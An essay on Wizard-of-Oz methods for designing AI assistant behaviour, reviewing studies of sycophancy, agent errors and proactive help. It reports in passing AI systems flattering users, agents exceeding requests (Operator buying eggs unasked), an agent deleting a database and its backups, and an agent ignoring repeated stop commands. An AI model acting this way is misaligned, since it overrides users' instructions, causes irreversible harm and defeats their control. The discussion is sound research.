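Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them more than the facts justify, is a particular danger in studies that judge an assistant by how much people like it. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which users could give higher ratings to exchanges that took judgment away from them, such as when the model scripted an emotionally important message word for word. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who were dependent on chatbots said that validation of their thoughts and feelings had somewhat increased their use, while those who were not dependent reported almost no effect.

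Flattery can also do harm outside the conversation. Cheng and colleagues summarize other research in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Sycophantic models also made people more certain and more extreme in their views without their noticing.

Making the assistant disagree more may not reduce how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analyzed messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a model that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. The affirming and challenging models both drew modestly more requests for verdicts (5.4 and 5.5 percent of messages, respectively) than the balanced one (4.4 percent).

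A human wizard can easily become sycophantic too, because disappointing someone who is typing to you is unpleasant. Suppose a parent in the toy kitchen says "two knifes" and asks whether that was right. "Great job!" would get a smile and probably a better rating than a correction. To catch this, the team can include a few tasks in which the participant is likely to make a mistake, and record whether it is still uncorrected at the end. If the sessions with the highest ratings also have the most uncorrected mistakes, the team should not base any rules on the ratings.

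### Whether behavior is better evidence than interviews

Defenders of Wizard-of-Oz studies can reply that watching people, despite its faults, is still better than asking them. Cheng and colleagues' results support this for past behavior. When one of the verdict-seeking uses was among a person's three most common, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time. An interviewer would have gotten a flattering and inaccurate picture. But that comparison set people's answers against years of ordinary use, and an hour with a wizard and an assigned task is much weaker evidence of how people really behave.

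Researchers also have to interpret participants' behavior. Labat and colleagues asked participants to label their own emotions in their first chat, and these labels differed notably from outside readers' labels. If readers can't reliably tell whether someone was annoyed, they will have even more trouble telling whether an answer served that person's long-term goals.

The defense is weakest on what people want for themselves. A team with only the 140,834 messages would have seen a growing demand for decisions and might have written a rule to supply them promptly. When asked, few participants wanted an assistant like that. But most had been unaware of their own behavior, so the useful answers came from showing them their records and then asking.

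A team can do this on a small scale. In the toy kitchen, it could ask parents beforehand what they hope to be better at in a month. After the session, it could replay several moments when they pressed the help button and ask, in neutral words, what they would want next time. A week later, the parents could come back and play once without the button and once with it. Amalberti and colleagues managed three weekly sessions with twelve people in 1993, so this plan is feasible. If parents who said they wanted to learn English still can't start a sentence alone, the team should reconsider the rule about giving them ready-made sentences.

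Three weeks may be long enough to notice that a parent has stopped trying, but probably not to learn whether the parent has also stopped practicing with a neighbor. A team that cares about such effects will have to look for them in a much larger trial with the trained assistant.

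## Whether a human can stand in for the model

Even when participants bring a real problem and believe they are talking to a machine, they are reacting to a person's replies. Their reactions may not carry over to the planned model if it would have replied differently. A wizard who is more capable than the model can lead the team to specify behavior that the model can't deliver. The team may also miss needs that arise only with a system that is faster or better informed than the wizard.

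### When the wizard is more capable

A wizard in the toy kitchen might notice that a parent sounds tired and stop offering explanations. If parents like this, the team may write a rule that the assistant should give a tired parent only a sentence to say aloud. To follow that rule, the model would have to notice tiredness as the wizard did, and it may not be able to.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests for help come from tired parents and that the wizard always notices, while the model detects 60 percent of the tired parents and misclassifies 20 percent of the others as tired. The model would leave out the explanation for 18 tired parents and 14 who weren't tired, so more than 40 percent of its short replies would go to the wrong people. It would also give the explanation to the other 12 tired parents. The earlier rule, to explain only if the parent asks, avoids this problem because the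 model receives a typed or spoken request much as the wizard does.

Those percentages are invented, and a team should measure the real ones, because beliefs about what models can't do go out of date quickly. The team could take a few dozen moments from the pilot sessions, give a current model the sound and pictures the finished assistant will receive, and compare the model's decisions with the wizard's. It should record the date and model version, and repeat the test before settling the rules.

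Facebook's assistant M shows the risk of assuming that software will eventually match the people standing in for it. Facebook offered M to a limited group of Messenger users from 2015 to 2018. Software handled what it could, and staff did the rest, including errands such as booking restaurants and buying gifts. M was not a Wizard-of-Oz study, since Facebook said openly that people supervised it, but it also used people to do what software could not. Facebook closed M without having replaced the staff. One plausible reason is that staff could handle almost any request, so users had no reason to limit themselves to what software could do. A wizard who never refuses a request can encourage participants in a study to do the same.

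Software can now run some of M's errands. OpenAI's agent Operator can buy groceries online, and it once did so for a journalist who had only asked it to find cheap eggs. So M doesn't show that such an assistant is impossible, but a team whose product depends on an ability that models still lack may have to wait years for it.

### When the model is more capable

When the wizard is too limited, it is harder to notice what the study misses. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how much a human and a model can differ. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision in a text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without advice. The model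 and the human advisers had similar instructions. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had, but only 64 percent of those with a human adviser believed it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

| Measure | Human adviser | ChatGPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's words per conversation | 64.5 | 525 |
| Length of conversation | 5.2 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
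| Adviser suggested an amount | 33% | 64% |
| Adviser affirmed what the person planned to do | 47% | 87% |
| Rating for rationality, out of 7 | 4.45 | 5.82 |
| Rating for trustworthiness, out of 7 | 4.35 | 5.64 |

The model averaged about 130 words a minute, including the time the other person spent reading or typing. Few professional typists could sustain that for four minutes, and a wizard also has to decide what to say.

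People also asked the model more questions about the charity and the ethics of the decision, and more often asked it outright for advice. This difference matters more to a team writing rules than the ratings do. If people ask fewer questions because the answers contain little information, a slow or poorly informed wizard will produce a log with too few questions, and the team may conclude that users don't have many.

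The gap would probably be smaller in a well-run study than the table suggests. The human advisers were ordinary participants without training, prepared facts or much reason to make an effort. A practiced wizard with a page of notes about the charity would have done better on everything except speed. People's beliefs about their adviser may also explain part of the difference. In the experiment by Cheng's team, people asked for more verdicts when they knew they were talking to an AI.

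Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the model, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Because neither kind of advice detectably changed donations, the experiment can't show whether the two would have had the same effect on a decision that people were more willing to reconsider. It therefore doesn't establish that a human can stand in for the model when only the final decision matters.

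Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly, 20 times, how it would split the money, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. In the conversations where it suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model accommodating the user's perspective. If a team had based its wizard protocol on the model's direct answers, the wizard would have imitated the model inaccurately. The protocol should draw on the model's conversations with people instead.

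#### Matching the pace is not enough

Delaying a model's replies to match human speed removes one difference between it and a human, but others remain. In the last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 or another participant argue for an assigned answer to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers called both "an advisor" and used software to delay the model's messages according to their length. The typical gap between messages was 30 seconds for the model and 32 for the humans.

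The model still persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the humans. Its messages were about four times as long, and 94 percent of the people who talked to it recognized it as an AI. Of those who talked to a human, 53 percent thought they were talking to an AI. A person typing short messages can therefore pass for an AI about half the time without trying, which is encouraging for researchers who need to hide a human wizard. But those participants were not reacting as they would have to GPT-5.

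Trust also developed differently with the model than with human advisers. Participants learned the correct answer after each of five conversations. If the model had been right in the first four, it persuaded 90 percent of people in the fifth, compared with 55 percent if it had been right in only half of them. For the human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Users probably need a clear warning when an assistant that has been right several times in a row is about to guess. But a team that watched only human wizards might see people already treating the advice with caution and leave out a rule requiring that warning.

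### Why people imitate a model's mistakes badly

A wizard who matched the model's speed and knowledge would still have to match its errors. Researchers have often left errors out. Mirnig observes in *To Err is Robot* that most research on social robots assumes they work faultlessly. Of the 54 robot experiments that Riek reviewed, only two (3.7 percent) reported measuring the wizard's errors. Other researchers have cited this figure as the share of studies that included deliberate errors, but a team can measure accidental errors without staging any.

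In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) tested whether people can make a machine's mistakes when asked to. They recruited ten design students who had all used machine learning in at least one project. The students played the image recognition system in a smart kitchen countertop, which was supposed to identify ingredients as someone added them to a bowl. They watched a video with 12 ingredients instead of a live participant.

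For each ingredient, the student first selected the right answer, then set a confidence score, and finally chose what the countertop would report. This could be the right label or one of four kinds of error:

- a similar item, such as salt for sugar
- an unrelated item, such as a carrot for sugar
- no answer at all
- an answer that came from looking at the wrong part of the picture

The screen showed the running accuracy, so that the student could steer toward a target.

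The students did this once with a target of 50 percent accuracy and once with a target of 70 percent, and averaged 59.1 and 68.7 percent. In the first round, they got about seven of the 12 ingredients right instead of six. The second result is about as close as anyone could get, since 70 percent of 12 is 8.4. Jansen and Colombo report that students hesitated to make errors at the start, but everyone did the 50 percent round first, so it isn't clear whether the lower target or the lack of practice was the problem.

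The students made roughly the right number of errors, but they chose errors that make sense to a person. They mostly confused similar items and hardly ever picked an unrelated one. One student found it "a bit weird" to report no answer for something plainly visible.

The students also assumed that the machine would find the same things difficult as they did. Coconut oil got a wrong answer in 85 percent of cases, compared with 31.8 percent for the other ingredients. One student explained that they had never used it and weren't sure what it looked like. A real recognizer's difficulties depend on its training images, not on a student's familiarity with the ingredient. Students treated eggs and carrots as easy because of their distinctive shapes, but forgot that a carrot may be grated.

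Students gave higher confidence scores to correct answers, which Jansen and Colombo count as another mismatch because a model can be just as confident when it is wrong. This is their weakest finding, since a well-calibrated model is also more confident, on average, when it is right, and whether the answer was correct explained only 13 percent of the variation in the students' scores. There is still a real problem, because the students knew which answers were wrong. Some even expected the machine to tell the user what kind of error it was making, but a model that could do that reliably could also avoid the error.

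The study is limited because all ten students came from one faculty, no actual user saw their errors, and the researchers did not run a real recognizer on the same video for comparison. Its findings about the kinds of errors are still believable, because the students worked under favorable conditions, with machine learning experience, a menu of errors, a target and a running score. A wizard typing free text in a live conversation lacks all of these except possibly the experience.

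#### Errors that the wizard doesn't believe

The experiment with GPT-5 suggests another difficulty, which is that people standing in for a model may be less persuasive when they defend answers they have rejected. The countertop could not show this because it displayed only a label. The human advisers answered every question themselves before they learned which answer to argue for. In the fifth conversation, those defending a wrong answer they had rejected persuaded 26 percent of people, while those defending a wrong answer they had originally chosen persuaded 43 percent. The model persuaded 63 percent when it was wrong.

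A wizard who stages an error defends something they know to be false, like the advisers who persuaded 26 percent. The groups were small, and the effect of the advisers' own beliefs was only borderline significant in the fifth conversation, though it was clearer across all five. If the effect holds up, participants will catch a wizard's errors more often than they would the model's, and the team will underestimate how much help users need checking answers.

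#### Why a language model is harder to imitate than a countertop

*Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why AI is hard to prototype. Designers are uncertain what the system will be able to do, and its possible outputs can be too numerous and varied to sketch. The paper sorts AI systems into four levels of difficulty. The lowest level includes systems such as face detectors, which learn from one fixed dataset and produce a small set of outputs. The highest includes systems such as search engines, which keep learning from their users and produce open-ended outputs.

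According to Yang and colleagues, simulators that follow prepared rules work for the lower two levels but not the upper two. The countertop is close to the bottom, and its designers could list four wrong labels for each ingredient in a short table. Nobody can write such a table for a language model, because a reply may be correct in every sentence but leave out the one fact the user needed, or answer a slightly different question.

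Since 2020, capable general models have reduced the uncertainty about abilities because a team can try one, but the team still doesn't know what post-training will add or damage. The variety of outputs has also grown. For example, a system that once could only suggest a reply to an email may now be able to send it.

### What goes wrong with real agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), lets researchers compare staged errors with actual ones. They collected 695 documented incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. They define an agent as an AI system that takes actions toward a user's goal, but in 65 percent of the incidents they included, the user was involved at every step.

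The table shows six of the 12 kinds. An incident could count under several of them. The last column is a judgment of how far a wizard could reproduce the failure in an ordinary session.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Whether a wizard could stage it in one session |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | Yes, if the wizard can act as well as write |
| The user can't tell where information came from | 224 | Yes, with prepared text |
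| Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | Partly, since the later effects may fall outside the session |
| The agent drifts from its role over repeated use | 56 | No |
| The user comes to depend on the agent | 54 | No |
| An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a human fails | 42 | Yes, with copies of files instead of real ones |

These counts show what journalists and others reported, not how often each failure happens. A deleted database is more likely to make the news than a slightly wrong summary, so scheduling errors in these proportions would be a mistake.

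The list is more useful for showing which kinds of error designers forget. The countertop's errors were all wrong outputs that the user would see at once, but many of the documented failures looked fine at first. Deloitte gave the Australian government a report containing invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm spotted them only after publication. Other failures happened too fast for anyone to react, as when a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

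A wizard searching through menus can't delete anything in nine seconds, but software can do it on the wizard's signal. The damage is harder to reproduce, because participants whose files are copies lose nothing and may not be bothered by a deletion that would horrify a real user.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends heavily on how the product divides the work, especially on how much the agent does before the person is next involved. The same model can fail in different ways in two products. This conclusion favors Wizard-of-Oz studies, because the team chooses how to divide the work and a human can act out that division quite faithfully. In one set of sessions, the wizard could ask before every purchase. In another, the wizard could buy everything on a list and report at the end. Participants' reactions would help to specify when the assistant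 should ask, even if the wizard imitated the model poorly in other ways.

For a wizard to stand in for the model, participants must be able to interrupt the wizard partway through an action. Otherwise, a team can't use the simulation to specify how an assistant should respond to "stop". One person in the collection watched an agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* reviewed 14 recent robot systems with a wizard and found only two that clearly allowed the wizard to correct or cancel an action already under way. Only three of the 14 papers discussed delay.

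### Narrowing the gap

#### Scripted error schedules

One practitioner interviewed by Schlögl and colleagues described adding an error "from time to time" to see how participants recovered. Jansen and Colombo suggest that the team set the number of errors of each kind in advance. The wizard then enters only the right answer, and the software, rather than the wizard, decides at random when to replace it with a wrong one. Researchers at Apple have also used deliberate errors in a wizard study.

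*RFM-HRI* (2026) is an example of a fixed schedule. Each participant asked a wizard-controlled robotic hospital cart for items in five trials, which came in random order. Four of the trials contained a failure, one each of speech, timing, comprehension and search, and the other went smoothly. This design efficiently compares reactions to four kinds of failure, but it can't show how much people would trust a real product, because people probably wouldn't keep using one that failed four times out of five.

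A realistic error rate has the opposite drawback. If an assistant makes an error in 5 percent of its replies and a session has 20 replies, about 36 percent of participants will see no errors. The team could use the high rate in sessions about recovery and the realistic one in sessions about trust.

Placing errors at random is also unrealistic. A model's errors tend to cluster on certain inputs, so a user may find that it is reliable on recipes but often wrong about oven temperatures, and learn to check only the temperatures. Users can't learn this when the errors are random. The team could assign a different error rate to each topic, but would first have to find out from a real model which topics it gets wrong.

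The schedule must also specify whether participants find out about an error. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant argued for a wrong answer to a question that participants had confidently gotten right. Among participants who had seen the correct answer after each previous conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67 percent, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Among those who had not, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not differ significantly. An error that participants never discover may therefore have no effect on their trust. A real user might discover an error a week later, which is difficult to reproduce in an hour.

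#### Replayed model failures

Teams can collect real model errors instead of inventing them. A few days of testing a prompted prototype, or the logs of an existing product, will provide examples. When a participant reaches a similar situation, the wizard sends the recorded error in place of a good reply. This keeps the model's fluent, confident wording, and the wizard doesn't have to write a convincing false answer from scratch.

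After replaying a model's recorded mistake, the wizard still has to handle the participant's next message. If the participant asks, "Are you sure?", the wizard has to decide whether the model would back down, repeat itself or invent a source. The recording doesn't show how the model would respond to this participant because it was made with someone else, and guessing would defeat the purpose of using a recording. The best solution is to let the model answer until the participant accepts or corrects the mistake, and then return control to the wizard. The participant would then be using a real model for the part of the session that matters most for a rule about errors.

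Recorded failures are also specific to the model that produced them. A collection from this year's prototype may include mistakes that next year's model no longer makes, and it will lack any new ones that post-training introduces. Teams will probably need to renew the collection whenever they change the underlying model.

#### Limits on the wizard's knowledge and time

The protocol can give the wizard only the information the model will receive, with no camera or notes from earlier sessions unless the model will have them too. This keeps the team from writing rules that depend on information the model won't get.

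Restricting wizards to make them more like the model in one respect can make them less like it in another. In the study by Miniota's team, for example, wizards replied much more slowly when they had a transcript but no live sound. A strict time limit would shorten the pauses, but also the replies, and people's replies are already much shorter than the model's.

Instructions can't make wizards forget what they know about people. A wizard who reads "I'm fine, just tell me what to say" will probably notice some irritation. The model may or may not notice it, and the wizard can't choose to miss it the way the model would.

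These limits make the wizard less capable, so they don't help where the model outperforms the wizard. There the wizard needs help, such as a searchable set of facts, long prepared answers or drafts from a model. With enough help, the wizard becomes an editor of the model's drafts, and the editing again hides the model's mistakes. An LLM playing the wizard matches a model's speed and answer length without an editor, but its faults may differ from those of the model the team eventually trains.

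After the sessions, a team can check how well the wizard stood in for the model by giving a current model the wizard protocol and the conversation up to each important decision, then comparing its decision with the wizard's. Suppose the model agrees with the wizard in 19 of 20 cases about when to stay silent, but in only 8 of 20 about when a parent has had enough. The team can write the rule about silence with some confidence. For the other rule, it should look for a signal the model can detect, such as a button press, or run more sessions with the model making that decision.

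## What recent studies found about how assistants should behave

A wizard can stand in for a model fairly well in studies of whether an assistant should speak, ask, act or wait. Four recent studies used wizards to examine these decisions. Two of the teams then built working systems, so their wizard findings can be compared with what happened when they used a real model.

### An agent that operates the screen

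A computer use agent is an AI system that carries out requests by clicking, typing and scrolling on a screen, as a person would. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Apple, studied how people want to work with one. The team first reviewed nine existing agents and showed a draft list of design questions to eight designers, engineers and researchers. The resulting taxonomy has 21 subcategories, grouped into four categories: the user's request, explanations of what the agent is doing, the user's control over it, and the user's understanding of what it can do.

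Twenty employees then tried a simulated agent. All had used an agent, seen a demonstration or read about one, and 14 were engineers. Each participant typed requests into a chat window and watched a web page over a video call. A researcher in another room moved the mouse and typed, then pressed a shortcut key that posted "task completed" in the chat. Participants could stop the agent with an interrupt button. Ten people looked for a vacation rental, and ten shopped on Apple's own website.

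The tasks covered six conditions:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | The user wants a trip to Springfield, and there are several Springfields |
| Correct result | The agent finds a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog |
| Navigation loop | The agent can't find a yellow iPad mini and keeps looking |
| Wrong selection | The agent picks the wrong dates |
| Monetary risk | The agent pays for a reservation |
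| Social risk | The agent opens a chat with customer service |

The paper describes six tasks per person but lists only five for each group in detail. The payment appears only in the rental group's list, and the customer service chat appears only in the shopping group's. If the lists are complete, only ten people reacted to each kind of risk.

### When to ask, what to show and when to get permission

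Participants disagreed about how the agent should handle ambiguous requests. One expected the agent to know which city was meant, as a personal assistant would. Another did not want it to guess at all, because it might open the page for one product and leave the user unaware that a second product had the same name. A third accepted a guess in one task but not in another, where the possible choices were completely different products.

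This third view explains much of the disagreement. A guess is easier to accept when a wrong one would do little harm and the user would notice it. People who were still exploring were often less willing to let the agent choose for them, but they also forgave its mistakes more readily. A rule about ambiguity therefore has to specify when the agent should ask.

As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the simulated agent's chat showed only that a task was complete or that the user had interrupted it. Participants who wanted a clarifying question were apparently imagining one, so they couldn't find out how they would feel about being asked a fifth question in ten minutes.

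People wanted the agent's actions to be visible but generally doubted that they would watch them, because they would save little time if they had to watch every click. Several preferred to do something else and get a short summary at the end, while others wanted brief updates that they could expand. One participant didn't need to be told that the agent was clicking the only button on the page, but did want to hear about any decision it had to make.

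Participants also disagreed about plans. Some always wanted to see one before the agent started, to check that it had understood them. Others thought a plan was worth reading only for a long, risky or unfamiliar task. Participants wanted to know if the agent departed from a plan they had approved.

Familiarity with the website affected how much guidance participants wanted, even when little was at stake. One participant would have wanted to go step by step through registering a bus card because they had never done it before. The shopping group may have needed less explanation than most people would, since they were using their own employer's store.

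Participants agreed more about permission. They consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, but they differed on exactly when it should ask. One wanted to hear nothing until the agent had filled in everything and only the final button remained. Another thought people would readily let an agent pay for a pizza after it had worked correctly a few times, but would be more careful with large purchases. When a task involved contacting other people, participants wanted the agent to hand control back to the user, even if the user was away from the screen.

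Cheng and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, so their findings can't show which is most common. Most of the evidence is about what participants said they would want. Their use of the interrupt button is better evidence because it shows what they did. Many participants pressed it when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and they commonly wanted to follow up with a new command. One would have told the agent to forget about the color yellow and move on. An agent should therefore be ready to continue from where the user stopped it.

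### Why finding no new category shows little

One author assigned each of the 612 quotes to a subcategory of the taxonomy and looked for any that needed a new one. A second author reviewed 103 of the quotes, five from each subcategory except safety, which had only three. This author would have coded 19 of them (18.4 percent) differently. After discussion, the two authors changed the coding of one quote.

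The researchers found no new subcategories and concluded that the sessions had validated all 21 as important. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the tasks and the codes came from the same taxonomy. Participants talked about ambiguity, errors and risk, but the researchers had staged all three in the tasks. Subcategories such as "contextual factors" are also broad enough to cover almost any remark.

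The second author's check was also unlikely to reveal a missing category, because it used quotes that already had a subcategory. It could reveal misplaced quotes, but it mainly shows that two people who knew the taxonomy could agree on how to apply it after talking.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy leaves out accessibility, although agents that operate a screen could be especially useful to people who can't easily do so themselves. The sessions did not reveal this gap, but a study with blind participants might soon have needed a new category. The taxonomy could accommodate what 20 technology workers said about two websites, which makes it a reasonable checklist. The team says the list may be incomplete and declines to recommend particular designs.

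Liang, Barik and colleagues later built the taxonomy into AgentUXlab, a tool for designing agents and running them in a browser, and had 14 people try it (*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). A team could use such a tool to let users try an agent that asks and one that guesses, which would be a better test than sorting more quotes.

### What the press made of it

According to heise's *Apple Study*, people prefer less powerful but transparent agents to powerful ones whose workings they can't see. The experiment could not have shown this, because all participants used the same simulated agent. The researchers also asked them to concentrate on the interaction rather than the performance of the underlying model.

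In the Apple study, some participants wanted the agent to pause and ask when a choice was ambiguous, while others wanted it to make a reasonable assumption. 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents* says participants told the agent to pause and ask, and heise also describes this as what users prefer. A team that relied on these press accounts could build an assistant that asks which Springfield the user means when the answer is already in the user's calendar.

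Both articles are more accurate in reporting that participants wanted to see what the agent was doing without managing every step, and that they wanted more control over purchases and messages to other people.

### When to speak up unasked

The Apple agent acted only after a request. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* studies the harder case of an assistant that offers help without being asked. In the study's Wizard-of-Oz phase, 14 participants explored whatever interested them in a dashboard of public data on fatal police use of force in the United States. Their backgrounds included journalism, police crime analysis and human rights.

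The wizard offered unrequested help 70 times, and participants took it up 38 times (54 percent). From these 38 episodes, the researchers derived eight kinds of help, such as explaining a label, undoing an unwanted filter or suggesting another view of the data. In one episode, a participant misread 35 percent as 70 percent, and the wizard corrected the mistake.

The other 32 episodes were more useful for deciding how the assistant should offer help. The kind of help was often suitable, but the moment was wrong or the participant didn't want it. In one case, a participant read out the name of a data source and added, "whatever that means". The wizard asked whether an explanation would help, and the participant politely declined. Explaining without asking first would have been more of an interruption.

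Using these episodes and the interviews, the team set three design goals:

1. The assistant should be able to stay silent, ask before helping, or help directly.
2. Users should be able to see what an intervention was based on and why the assistant made it.
3. Users should control what the assistant can observe and how far it may take the initiative.

The researchers treated uptake as a sign that help was usable, without claiming it was the best possible help. They also analyzed only the moments when the wizard spoke, which left out cases where a participant needed help and the wizard stayed silent.

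### Which design goals survived in a working system

The team then built SpotMe, a browser extension that uses an existing model, GPT-5.4, with written instructions and no new training. Every 15 seconds, it sends the model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model bases its decision to interrupt or not on the strength of the evidence, the benefit of helping, the downside of staying silent, and the harm an unwanted or mistaken interruption would do. Each decision took 13.2 seconds on average.

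Those four considerations came from earlier research on how people and computers share initiative. The wizard sessions gave the team a list of things the assistant could do, but not the method for choosing among them.

The team also used the sessions to decide how much recent activity to show the model. They tested settings on the 38 episodes in which participants had accepted help. This could show whether the model detected opportunities to help, but the other 32 episodes would have been a better test of whether it refrained from offering help at the wrong time.

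Sixteen people used SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. They explored the dashboard with its help, then inspected a log of its decisions, and finally adjusted its settings.

| Design goal | What happened with SpotMe | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, asking or direct help | Seven people chose to allow direct help, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted silence, and three said it depended | Exceptions, such as breaking the silence for a serious misreading |
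| Visible reasons | All 16 said that seeing its decisions to stay silent helped them understand it | For five people, an explanation of how it inferred a state such as confusion from what it observed |
| Control over observation and initiative | Of nine people who left every input on, four limited it to asking or silence | A way to ignore private conversation while still listening |

The team was able to implement all three goals, and people used them. The second goal also expanded to cover the assistant's silence. In the wizard phase, participants had wanted to know why the assistant had spoken. With SpotMe, three people thought its silence meant it was slow or waiting for a question, until they saw in the log that it had considered speaking and decided against it.

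Ordinary software partly enforced the third goal. Before input reached the model, the software removed anything the user had switched off. It also checked each decision against the user's limits. A team doesn't have to rely on the model to follow rules that software can enforce this way.

Timing remained difficult. Thirteen of the 16 participants broadly agreed that SpotMe stepped in at appropriate moments, but one felt pressured when it responded before they had finished a thought. Asking before helping didn't suit everyone either, as one participant expected that answering every offer would become tedious and preferred direct help that they could ignore. The Apple participants had no opportunity to experience this tedium.

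The log also affected how people behaved. Two participants began highlighting text or asking leading questions because they had learned what SpotMe tracked, and three others expected to make a similar effort if they turned off one of its inputs. A wizard study that hides how the assistant works would be unlikely to reveal this.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* can't show that the three goals made the assistant better, because no participant used a version without them. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, starting with all inputs on and direct help allowed. They chose their final settings at the end of one session and might not keep them for a month.

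### Help that comes only on request

*PAPEL* shows the opposite problem, an assistant that waits too long. Its wizard spoke only after the parent pressed a button. Five parents each played with their children for 20 minutes, and the wizard's answers drew mainly on materials recommended by an experienced kindergarten English teacher. A voice changer and a slight delay made the wizard seem more like a machine.

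The assistant's answers helped parents with words and ideas for the next step in a game. But parents also got stuck in ways they could not put into a question. One felt that starting from fixed teaching goals made the game forced, and didn't know how to get out of it. Another, who kept asking for translations and passing them on to her child, wanted the assistant to remind her to make things more fun. Two parents were also clear that the assistant should not take over.

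The team concluded that parents needed help finding suitable content, expressing it, balancing play with teaching, and knowing what to ask when play stalled. As a compromise on the last of these, the finished system still replies only when the parent addresses it, but it can add a suggestion the parent didn't ask for. A small panel also shows words and ideas for play.

Sixteen new parent-child pairs then used both PAPEL and Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot instructed to follow the same four design principles. Parents and children averaged 163.9 conversational turns with PAPEL and 78.9 with Doubao. Parents also combined play and teaching in a single remark more often when using PAPEL, but they reported making more effort and did not find it significantly more helpful.

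The comparison can't show that the extra suggestions caused the extra conversation, because PAPEL could also follow the game through a camera and a microphone, while Doubao received only what the parent typed or dictated. The researchers also did not measure how much English the children learned. Still, the results are another reason to distrust ratings, since parents rated the two systems about equally helpful even though conversation doubled.

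One parent complained that the assistant had talked for so long that the child was no longer paying attention. This supports the rule about short replies suggested earlier for the toy kitchen.

### Asking a question instead of giving an answer

Of the four studies, only *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* compared different kinds of behavior in its wizard sessions and measured the result. Twenty people trained in mechanical engineering had to design a bracket for a ship's engine, using software that generates 3D parts from a designer's requirements. All of them knew the software, but not its generative feature.

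The researchers divided the designers into four groups of five. In the first group, the wizard only asked questions, even in reply to a question. In the second, the wizard encouraged planning and sketching, and gave suggestions and factual answers. Outside experts supported the third group however they liked, but could not tell the designers what to do. The fourth group had no assistant.

The researchers gave each bracket one point for each of five requirements, such as passing a structural test and leaving room for the bolts.

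| Support | Average score out of 5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 | 55.5 minutes |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 81.7 minutes |
| Experts' own approach | 3.4 | 42.5 minutes |
| None | 1.0 | 59.0 minutes |

The supported designers averaged 3.5 points. Eleven of their 15 brackets passed the structural test, while none of the five unsupported brackets did. Extra time doesn't explain the higher pass rate, since two of the three supported groups were faster on average than the unsupported group. With five people in each group, the differences between the kinds of support could easily be due to chance.

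The most useful questions made designers picture the bracket in the real world. When the wizard asked how the bolt clearances would affect servicing, one designer realized there was no room for a tool and fixed the design. But questions also did harm. One designer had set the forces correctly, but began to doubt them when the wizard asked what would happen if they were wrong, and changed them for the worse. Another became more confident in a mistaken assumption after explaining it in reply to a question.

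Two designers in the second group kept their faulty settings even after the wizard pointed them out directly. An assistant should probably start with a question and become more direct if the answer shows a misunderstanding, but the researchers did not test that sequence.

The scores also depend on what the wizard knew. The researcher who played the first two assistants had experience in mechanical engineering and a list of mistakes that designers had made in an earlier study. The benefit came from questions chosen by someone who could recognize a wrongly placed force. GPT-4o often misread what designers were doing in the team's later work, so it could follow the same rule and still ask about the wrong things.

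### What the sessions reveal well and what they never tested

These studies are most informative about when an assistant should speak, ask first, act or hand control back, because a wizard can do each of these and a participant can react on the spot. They are also good for showing that people want different things, and sometimes why, as with the two kinds of wrong guess in the Apple study. They are less reliable for estimating how common each preference is.

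These studies show much less about how an assistant should behave when nobody is watching. Many Apple participants expected to leave an agent working in the background, but the study had them watch it and think aloud. The researchers therefore didn't see how people respond when they return to find a mistake, such as a reservation for the wrong week. They have only participants' predictions of what they would do, which are a poor substitute for seeing whether people read the agent's summary.

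None of the wizards deliberately told participants something false but convincing. The staged errors in the Apple study were loops and wrong selections, which a person looking at the screen could catch. Rules about how an assistant should express doubt or correct itself an hour later would need other evidence.

The sessions also gave participants no reason to ask for anything harmful, so the results can't guide rules about refusals. The Apple sessions offer little on safety, which only three of the 612 quotes address. No participant used a simulated assistant for weeks, long enough to become dependent on it or tired of its questions.

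SpotMe and PAPEL show that developers can carry some of a wizard's behavior over to a working system. Both teams used written instructions and ordinary software around existing models. Neither trained a model on the rules, so it remains unknown whether the behavior would survive post-training.

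## Writing behavioral rules from the sessions

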